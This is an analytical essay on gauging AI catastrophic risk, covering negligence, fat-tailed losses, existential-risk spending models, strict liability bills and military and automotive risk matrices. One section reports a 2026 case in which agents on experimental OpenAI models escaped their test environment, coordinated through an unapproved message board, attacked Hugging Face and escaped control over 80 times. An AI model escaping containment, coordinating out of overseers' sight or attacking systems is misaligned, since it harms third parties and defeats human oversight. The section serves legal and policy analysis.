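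Courts also apply the test to a narrow set of choices. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. By analogy, a court could find a developer negligent for skipping a safety test, but it would be unlikely to ask whether training the model was reasonable. Whether training was reasonable is much closer to the question SB 1047's ban raises.

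### When the loss has no ceiling

Hand's formula requires a figure for L, the size of the loss. For a barge, L is the price of the barge and its cargo, but the loss from an AI catastrophe could be almost any size. An analyst can multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results, though the sum may not converge to a finite value.

Suppose a hazard can cause losses of $1 billion, $10 billion, $100 billion and so on, and that a $1 billion loss has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. The table shows how much each size of loss adds to the expected yearly loss, depending on how quickly the probability falls as losses get larger.

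| Size of loss | Each step 20 times less likely | Each step 10 times less likely | Each step 5 times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $100 billion | $2.5 million | $10 million | $40 million |
| $1 trillion | $1.25 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| All sizes, with no ceiling | $20 million | Infinite | Infinite |

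Statisticians call distributions like these fat-tailed, which means that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get bigger. With a thin tail, such as that of a bell curve, the probability soon drops to practically nothing. In the last column, the rarest and least understood disasters account for most of the expected loss. The total is $150 million a year if the analyst stops at $1 trillion, but $630 million if the analyst stops at $100 trillion. The analyst can't determine the right stopping point from accident records.

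The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that catastrophic climate change has this character, and called his result the dismal theorem. It has four steps:

1. Analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes can vary from a limited record that contains no catastrophes, so they are unsure of the spread itself.
2. To allow for this, they average over many possible spreads. Some of those are very wide, so the average has a fat tail even if each possibility is an ordinary bell curve.
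3. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In the formula that economists often use for this, its value grows without limit as consumption falls toward zero.
4. As outcomes get worse, the value of a dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected value of a dollar that society is sure to have in the future is therefore infinite, and people today should give up almost everything to provide it.

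More data would make the tail thinner, but no finite amount would remove it. Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. He thought analysts could always get a finite number by capping the worst outcome, but that their conclusions would then depend heavily on the cap they chose.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and consumption approaching zero is treated as infinitely bad. He also pointed out that, contrary to what the theorem implies, societies accept small risks of enormous disasters, such as asteroid strikes, without spending everything they have to prevent them. Robert Pindyck objected that if losses are limited, a fat tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. There are also several possible catastrophes, and nobody can give up nearly all their income to prevent each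 of them.

These objections rule out an infinite loss but leave most of the practical difficulty. If the worst possible loss is eight billion deaths, valued at $10 million each, it comes to $80 quadrillion. A safeguard that reduced the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $80 billion, and a reduction of one in a billion would be worth $80 million. Nobody can tell those two safeguards apart by testing a model, so a court could not tell whether a developer that refused to spend $1 billion on one had been negligent.

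### Jones's estimate for existential risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), is the most careful attempt to weigh precautions against expected loss for AI. It limits the loss by counting only the lives of people already alive, at ordinary values. Jones starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

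Jones models society as a single typical person who divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk. At the end of a fixed period, everyone either dies or survives. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the probability of extinction, V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. This is Hand's marginal test applied to a whole society, which keeps spending until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a 1 percent risk and a deliberately low η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

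In the full model, η depends on how much society has already spent. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the decade, or about $13,400 per American annually, which would reduce the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This estimate gives no weight to future generations. Including a future population as large as today's raises the share to 29.5 percent.

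Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, which combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it. At a risk of 0.1 percent, with the other assumptions unchanged, society should spend nothing.

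Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a similar result from a different model. They find that even at AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimates of existential risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it.

Both papers make a strong case that current spending, which Growiec and Prettner put at close to zero percent of GDP, is too low. They help much less in deciding what one company owes. Jones's answer depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and he assumed a range for that because nobody has measured it. A negligence case would depend on the same quantity for one particular safeguard. The results also concern society's total budget, so a developer could accept all of them and still deny that any given filter or test was worth its cost.

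### Benefits lost to caution

Jones's model takes the development of AI as given and treats safety as something society buys. Some safety measures instead delay the technology, which postpones whatever good it would have done. In an earlier paper (2024), Jones considered whether to accept a one-time risk of killing everyone in return for much faster economic growth. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Extra income is worth less to people as they get richer, but years of life don't lose value in the same way.

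About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a powerful model would lead to medical advances that prevent 1 percent of those deaths. Delaying the model for a year would then result in 600,000 more deaths. With a world population of eight billion, that is about the expected number of deaths from a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 13,000. If the advances would prevent 10 percent of deaths, the reduction would have to be more than 1 in 1,300.

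Neither very large benefits nor a very large danger automatically outweighs the other. The size of each is a guess, so a developer can claim that the lost cures would matter as much as the catastrophe a critic predicts. Hand's formula limits this problem somewhat, because the burden includes only what the particular precaution would give up. Testing a model for two more weeks delays its medical benefits by two weeks, whereas never releasing it gives them all up.

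### Damages that nobody can collect

Negligence law makes companies careful by threatening them with damages, but that threat weakens as the harm grows beyond what they can pay. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million a year to society. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $5 million a year in expected damages. A developer that cared only about its own finances would refuse to spend $60 million on the safeguard, even though the law required it.

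When someone dies, their family can often sue, but damages usually reflect what the survivors lost, which may be far below the $10 million that agencies use. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

Since negligence cases usually begin with an injury, a developer could also run a 1 in 10,000 risk for years without any court examining it. If the disaster then happened, jurors would struggle to believe the risk had ever looked small. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who considered the decision in advance thought it should. Of those told that a flood had followed, more than half thought the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

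In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes adding punitive damages to smaller, related accidents, even where nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. Suppose a developer creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a $10 million accident with the same cause. Punitive damages of $10 billion for the accident would have an expected cost to the developer of $1 billion, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe.

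The idea deals with the limit on assets, but a court would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not happened. There is also a constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the actual damages will rarely be lawful, and in this example they would be a thousand times the actual damages.

### The Hugging Face attack in court

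A current case shows how lawyers argue about foreseeability and safeguards when an AI developer has caused small-scale harm. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed that the agents had coordinated the attack through a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

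California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It has since admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

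That history is strong evidence that an escape was likely enough to plan for. But the count of 80 isn't enough to estimate Hand's P without the number of test runs and the seriousness of each escape.

On the burden of precautions, the complaint alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. OpenAI could reasonably answer that a test of what a model can do is worthless if the model refuses to do it. That is a reason to remove refusals, but it doesn't excuse weak containment or poor monitoring. OpenAI would have lost much less information by sealing the testing environment better than by leaving refusals in place.

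*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. OpenAI says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Its point about other laboratories has some support. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But common practice is not a complete defense. In another tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tug owners responsible for not carrying radios that could receive storm warnings, although most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

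The actual loss was small. The stolen data that reporters knew of by late July consisted of answers to a cybersecurity test. Bonta relies on what could happen next time, and writes that any product that depends on a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk. His argument rests on unlikely but severe losses, and he does not estimate their probability or their size in dollars.

Smalley reports that Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and asked for an injunction, the return of lost money and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, so the injunction matters far more. Bonta did not plead negligence, but reasonableness is still likely to come up because California courts treat an interference with the public as a nuisance only if it is substantial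 and unreasonable, and they weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct.

Four nonprofits used the same unfair competition law to seek an injunction against five frontier developers, including OpenAI, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June suit over ChatGPT does plead negligence, along with strict liability.

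### Strict liability as an alternative

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI is also ultrahazardous, because its own developers describe guardrails as imperfect and some risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care requires.

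Under strict liability, the developer rather than the court weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected loss. A developer that expects to pay for every catastrophe will buy the $60 million safeguard because it saves $100 million in expected damages. It will refuse the same safeguard at $300 million, as Hand's formula allows, but it will then have to pay for any harm that follows. Strict liability also makes the developer consider expected damages when deciding whether to build or release the model at all, a decision negligence courts rarely examine.

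In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model state law along these lines, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. They could not argue in their defense that the model had acted autonomously.

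The bill counts deaths and injuries toward these totals if one developer's models cause them within 12 months, even in separate events. It can therefore cover a series of smaller attacks that the state disclosure laws leave out. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole loss and could seek a share from the others. The bill exempts users and the businesses that deploy a model, whereas Porcaro suggests the company hosting a model and the person using it might share the liability.

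Courts might not accept the theory without a statute. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine traditionally covers physical injury and property damage, so it fits a bioweapon attack better than a data theft like the one at Hugging Face. The *Restatement* also excludes activities in common use. More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies train frontier models, so the result could depend on whether a court defined the activity as using models or training them.

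A more basic objection is that developers would pay for the harm their models do but could not charge for all the good they do. If a model helps researchers find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients. A developer that bears the full cost of accidents but receives only a fraction of the benefits may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Negligence law has the same problem to some extent, but it lets a careful company avoid liability. The bill reduces this effect by covering only catastrophes.

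Strict liability also doesn't change the fact that a developer can't pay more than its assets. The $60 million safeguard would still save the developer with $50 billion only $5 million in expected damages, so the developer would still refuse it. American nuclear law deals with part of this problem by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The model bill has no insurance requirement. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that its bill would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This is plausible for accidents that a company could pay for and survive, which are the smaller catastrophes.

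The bill still requires some judgments of reasonableness. If a developer has released a model's weights, it is liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years. A court would have to decide what the developer should have foreseen about a model that strangers had modified, which is among the hardest questions in a negligence case. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the developer could reply that the attacker would have succeeded without the model.

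## Risk matrices

Hand's formula needs a probability and a size of loss, and engineers seldom have exact figures for either. Many instead use a risk matrix, a table that combines bands of likelihood and severity into a rating such as "high" or "low," which determines what they do next. Risk matrices look promising for AI because people who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree on a broad band.

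### The US military's matrix

One of the best-known risk matrices comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. The standard covers hazards in weapons, vehicles and other military equipment, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) instruction still refers to it.

Engineers start by choosing the worst severity category that fits a hazard:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
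- Critical: a permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal: an injury that costs someone a day's work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: a lesser injury, or a loss below $100,000.

They then choose a probability level. The standard describes the levels in words, and an appendix suggests numbers for them. The two choices together give the rating:

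| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

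A sixth level, Eliminated, is only for hazards that can no longer occur. Engineers may not assign it because of training, warnings or protective equipment.

Suppose a truck's brakes have a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing and killing someone during the truck's service life. The hazard is Catastrophic and Remote, so its rating is Serious. A backup brake that cut the chance to 1 in 2 million would make the hazard Improbable and lower its rating to Medium.

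The rating also depends on the unit of exposure, which can be a flight hour, a missile firing, a year or the life of a vehicle. A fatal fault that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours is Remote per hour, so its rating is Serious. Over an aircraft's life of 8,000 hours, the same fault has about an 8 percent chance of occurring, which makes it Probable and the rating High. The standard requires each program to document its numerical definitions of probability but allows some choice of unit.

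### Who accepts the risk

The rating determines which official must accept the risk, not whether the army may use the truck. The military can't expose anyone to a known hazard until that official formally accepts the remaining risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, the program manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to a program executive officer, who oversees several programs, and a High risk goes to the head of acquisition for the whole service. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

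The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the proper authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation." This is about as circular as the definition of unreasonable risk in the guide to SB 1047, but it identifies who has to decide and creates a record of the decision. Because a senior enough official can accept a High risk, the military matrix has no upper limit like HSE's.

The acceptance rule would be easy to adapt to AI. Under the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, a developer can accept its own risks at any level. A legislature could instead let a company's managers accept a Medium risk, require its board to accept a Serious one, and reserve High risks for a regulator. Someone outside the project would need to check the ratings, because a manager who wants to release a model or deliver a truck has a reason to prefer an estimate just under 1 in a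 million to one just over it.

### The car industry's version

Carmakers use a different scheme for electronic systems, under the international standard ISO 26262. Krisper's *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) explains that engineers score each hazard on three scales: severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3. Exposure means how often drivers are in a situation where the hazard matters. A high controllability score means drivers would struggle to avoid the harm.

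Engineers add the three scores. A total of 10 gives integrity level D, which requires the most rigorous development, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give levels C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

A sudden loss of braking in a car can kill (severity 3), drivers need their brakes on almost every trip (exposure 4), and most could not avoid a crash (controllability 3). The total is 10, so the braking system needs level D. If most drivers could stop safely with a separate emergency brake, the controllability score would fall to 2 and the level to C. According to Krisper, moving from D to C halves the development effort, so lowering one score by a point can save a lot of money.

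The scales leave room for argument about that point. A situation gets an exposure score of 2 if the great majority of drivers meet it a few times a year, and 3 if an average driver meets it at least once a month. A driver who meets icy roads seven times a year falls between the two scores. For a deadly, uncontrollable hazard on ice, the system needs level B if the score is 2 and level C if it is 3.

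Adding the scores makes sense only if each step on a scale multiplies the risk by about the same factor. Krisper objects more broadly that the numbers on such scales only show order, like places in a race, so arithmetic on them has no clear meaning.

Engineers set the level based on what a failure could do, without estimating how likely the electronics are to fail. The level determines how much work they must do to prevent a failure. For hardware, that work includes checking the rate of random failures against a target, which for level D is typically below 1 in 100 million per hour.

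### Cox's criticism

The best-known critique of risk matrices is a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Tony Cox. He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10 percent. In many pairs, both hazards get the same rating, and in others the smaller risk gets the higher rating.

One of his examples, which Krisper retells, compares two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the severity of the small spill is negligible and that of the large one is at least marginal. An older version of the military matrix therefore rates the small leak Medium and the large one High, and the 2012 version rates them Medium and Serious. Both versions rank the leaks in the wrong order, because the small leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds)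 a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

The numerical bands allow much larger errors:

| Hazard | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 in a million | $10 million | Serious | $20 |
| B | 9 in 10,000 | $9 million | Medium | $8,100 |
| C | 9 in 1,000 | $90,000 | Low | $810 |

Hazard B has about 400 times the expected loss of hazard A but a better rating. Even hazard C, rated Low, has about 40 times A's expected loss. Much of this mismatch comes from the Remote band, which covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. An engineer could cut the chance of a fatal accident from 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 900,000 without changing the hazard's rating.

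Cox shows that prioritizing hazards with a risk matrix can be worse than choosing at random when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe harms tend to be rarer. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with a cut at 0.5 between low and high, and every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard low if it is low on both scales and medium if it is high on only one. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 gets a medium rating, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.035. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both gets a low rating, but its risk is 0.14. In this example every medium hazard is less risky than every low one, so a manager who used the matrix to choose between a medium hazard and a low one would always fix the less risky one first.

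Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, partly because organizations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on 12 infections and contaminants that blood transfusions can transmit. The correlation was strongly negative (−0.81), but the matrix still separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added four hypothetical infections based on the trend in their data. However, the low category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. The paper concludes that the problem is real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions rather than determine them.

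### Arbitrary scales

Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel found further problems with risk matrices in the oil and gas industry. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of their work, reports that 25 of the 30 papers they reviewed gave worse hazards higher scores, while the other five gave them lower scores. The choice of scoring direction can change which hazard ranks first.

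Suppose a company scores likelihood and severity from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) and multiplies them. A rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and a moderate hazard scores 3 × 3 = 9, so the moderate hazard comes first. If the company reverses both scales, so that 1 means most likely or most severe, the catastrophe scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the moderate hazard still scores 9. The lowest score is now the most urgent, so the catastrophe comes first.

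Thomas and his colleagues also found that small changes in the boundaries between categories could change how the hazards ranked. In one of their examples, the top category begins at $20 million, so a loss of that size gets the same score as a $50 billion loss, roughly what BP lost in the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout. They found no published study showing that risk matrices improve decisions.

### Design rules and the case for matrices

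Cox proposed three rules for a better matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out:

1. Every risk in the top rating (red) must be greater than every risk in the bottom rating (green).
2. A hazard that gets steadily worse in both likelihood and severity must pass through an intermediate rating (yellow) on its way from green to red.
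3. Equal risks should get equal ratings. No matrix can achieve this everywhere, because lines of equal risk are curves and the edges of cells are straight, so Cox required it only for red and green.

For a three-by-three matrix with three colors, only one coloring satisfies all three rules. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

The military matrix satisfies the first rule for money losses. With the suggested bands, a High hazard has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and a Low hazard has one of less than $1,000. The matrix's errors involve the ratings between High and Low.

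Cox's coloring is awkward for AI because it rates every hazard in the lowest likelihood band green, even a catastrophe. It does this because the band extends down to zero and so includes hazards with almost no expected loss. His proof assumes that severity has a fixed maximum. If losses can grow without limit, the band's highest-severity cell also includes hazards with an enormous expected loss, and no single color is right for it.

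Defenders of matrices make more modest claims for them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that biased or inexperienced people can produce misleading ratings, but thinks matrices encourage discussion and bring some consistency. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents them as a way to screen hazards and decide which to deal with first. Better design can also help. Cambridge University's Winton Centre drew a matrix whose cells get larger as the risk increases, and Britain's 2020 National Risk Register used that shape. But in the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, people who used the new design correctly answered only 11 of 18 questions comparing risks.

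Risk matrices are easiest to defend for a program with hundreds of hazards, where a quick sort saves time and someone has to take responsibility for each hazard. Cox's results don't undermine that use, although a wrong rating can still send a decision to the wrong official. Matrices are much harder to defend when a regulator needs to know whether a single AI model's risk is above or below a line.

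### Likelihood bands and risk tiers for AI

Several proposals apply this approach to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that nuclear engineers use to trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. Engineers can often calculate the probability of each sequence from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in ways that nobody has listed.

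In their framework, assessors therefore work through a list of a model's capabilities, areas of knowledge and ways of acting on the world. For each one, they trace how it could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. A workbook combines these estimates into a report card. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions, so a critic can dispute one assumption without rejecting the whole assessment.

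Multiplying broad probability bands produces an even broader one. Suppose assessors put the yearly chance of a serious attempt at a biological attack using a model between 1 in 10 and 1. They put the chance that the attacker gets past the model's safeguards, and the chance that the laboratory work then succeeds, each between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The yearly probability of a successful attack is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, so a fatal attack would rate anywhere from Serious to High on the military matrix. The likely range is somewhat narrower, because the extremes require all three probabilities to be at the same end of their bands.

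Experts meeting at Oxford in 2025 discussed risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm, each with safeguards attached. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) suggests names such as "acceptable," "risky," "dangerous" and "unacceptable." In its example, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. If "serious harm" meant an accident with 50 deaths and the chance were annual, the 1 percent risk would be 50 times HSE's limit.

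The group favored numerical estimates where the evidence supports them. It considered cybersecurity a good candidate because organizations already report many attacks and small incidents will probably come before large ones. Where the margin of error is too large, the group would define tiers by scenarios, with partial signs of a harm in the lower tiers and the full harm in the highest. If that also fails, it would base the tiers on what the model can do.

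The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The final version, from July 2025, asks developers to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add estimates of risk, which they can express as numbers, in a matrix or in words such as "moderate." The Code does not set one level of acceptable risk for all developers.

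### Filling in the catastrophic column

This example applies the military matrix to the harms in the AI bills. The yearly probabilities below are hypothetical, with a low and a high estimate for each hazard.

| Hazard | Severity | Low estimate | Rating | High estimate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps cause a pandemic that kills a million people | Catastrophic | 1 in 2 million | Medium | 1 in 50 | High |
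| Model carries out a deadly attack on a power grid | Catastrophic | 1 in 5,000 | Serious | 1 in 20 | High |
| Model escapes its developer's control and causes deaths | Catastrophic | 1 in 10 million | Medium | 1 in 10 | High |
| Warehouse robot kills one worker | Catastrophic | 1 in 3,000 | Serious | 1 in 2,000 | Serious |

All four hazards are Catastrophic because that category begins with a single death, so their ratings depend entirely on likelihood. Accident records could narrow the estimate for the robot. The estimates for the pandemic differ by a factor of 40,000, and which one is used determines whether a program manager or the service's top acquisition official decides whether to accept the risk. On the low estimates, the robot gets a worse rating than the pandemic, although the pandemic's expected death toll is 1,500 times higher.

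A regulator could extend the severity scale. The Ministry of Defence's guidance requires each axis to cover the full range of possible outcomes, and ten bands, each ten times as severe as the last, would run from one death to the whole human population. The likelihood scale would also need more bands below 1 in a million. If each tenfold increase in deaths required a tenfold lower probability for the same rating, the boundary between ratings would be a rough, stepped version of the FN limit line with a slope of minus one. The regulator would still have to estimate the probability.

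### Rating software without a probability

Under the military standard, engineers decide how thoroughly to check software by combining the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has. They don't use the standard's main matrix for this because, according to the standard, the chance of a software function failing is hard to determine and cannot come from historical data. If software could cause a catastrophe and nobody could step in to stop it, engineers must analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they don't finish that work, the program must record the software's contribution to risk as High, and the program manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk.

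This treatment of missing evidence suits AI much better than an invented probability does. A developer that had not done the required tests could not get a good rating by guessing that an accident was unlikely. But some of the tasks would need replacing, because engineers can't learn much about a neural network's behavior by reading its code. The control scale would also need to change, because it requires the strictest checks for software that operates machinery and lighter ones for software that only informs a person's decisions. A chatbot that helped someone make a pathogen would therefore face lighter checks than an autopilot.

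An appendix also suggests counting the independent barriers between a software defect and a catastrophe. The risk is High with no barriers, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. An AI developer might count its model's refusals, a filter on dangerous requests and a check on customers' identities as three barriers. But if the same trick defeated both the refusals and the filter, those two would count as one, and the rating would rise from Low to Medium. Testing whether one attack gets past two safeguards is far easier than estimating the yearly chance of a pandemic.

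### What "low" means

AI developers often describe catastrophic risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its models, for example, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible." Published scales give such words quite different meanings:

| Scale | "Low" | "Very low" |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of infection, adapted from Britain's National Health Service | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
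| Exposure in ISO 26262 | A few times a year for most drivers | Less than once a year for most drivers |

A car engineer could rate an event that happens every other year as "very low". Even within the military standard, "Low" is used in two ways. The main matrix never rates a catastrophic hazard Low, however improbable it is, but under the appendix's test, a software defect that could contribute to a catastrophe rates Low if three barriers remain.

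Two readers of a company's report therefore have little reason to interpret "low" the same way unless the company defines it, and even a definition may not be enough. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by David Budescu and colleagues, who found that people interpreted such descriptions very differently even when given guidelines on their meaning. The article also reports that about three-quarters of the answers on a typical five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, so the scores may also reflect a habit of avoiding the extremes.

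A company could reduce the confusion by printing a range beside the word each time, such as "low (between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year, for all users together)." Readers could then compare the estimate with a limit such as HSE's 1 in 5,000, which falls inside this range. If the company can't defend any range, "low" expresses its confidence in the model, and a regulator can't compare that with a limit.

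## Absence of unreasonable risk in automated driving

Car engineers have to give "unreasonable risk" a working meaning because safety standards such as ISO 26262, which covers car electronics, define safety as the absence of it. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts." *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that developers of driverless cars have adopted these definitions, so the unreasonable-risk standard already applies to AI systems that can kill people.

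The definition is hardly more exact than the "reasonable person" in the guide to SB 1047. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in fog. It makes the definition more usable by having companies write down risk acceptance criteria. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that these criteria define the level at which a risk becomes unreasonable, and it treats "acceptable," "tolerable" and "reasonable" as synonyms. HSE, however, distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it.

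A company then sets a validation target, which is the evidence it needs to show that the system meets a criterion. Suppose the criterion is at most one injury crash per million miles. If crashes happen at random, 3 million miles of driving without an injury crash would show with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the criterion.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published its method for deciding that a release is free of unreasonable risk. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, divided the problem into layers, which cover the vehicle and its hardware, the way it drives, and the running of the service. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, then set out twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it deploys a new configuration:

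| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| System safety | Analysis of what could cause each hazard, including foreseeable misuse, against a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | Difficulty of each possible attack, set against the damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Pass or fail on each written requirement, and the risk from any failures |
| Collision avoidance | Performance when other road users create a conflict, against a reference driver |
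| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Separate review of events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High-severity crashes | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could badly injure someone, and how often new ones turn up |
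| Conservative severity estimates | A rating of each bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behavior, rated on a risk matrix |
| Field safety | Monitoring of cars on the road, with the option of suspending service |

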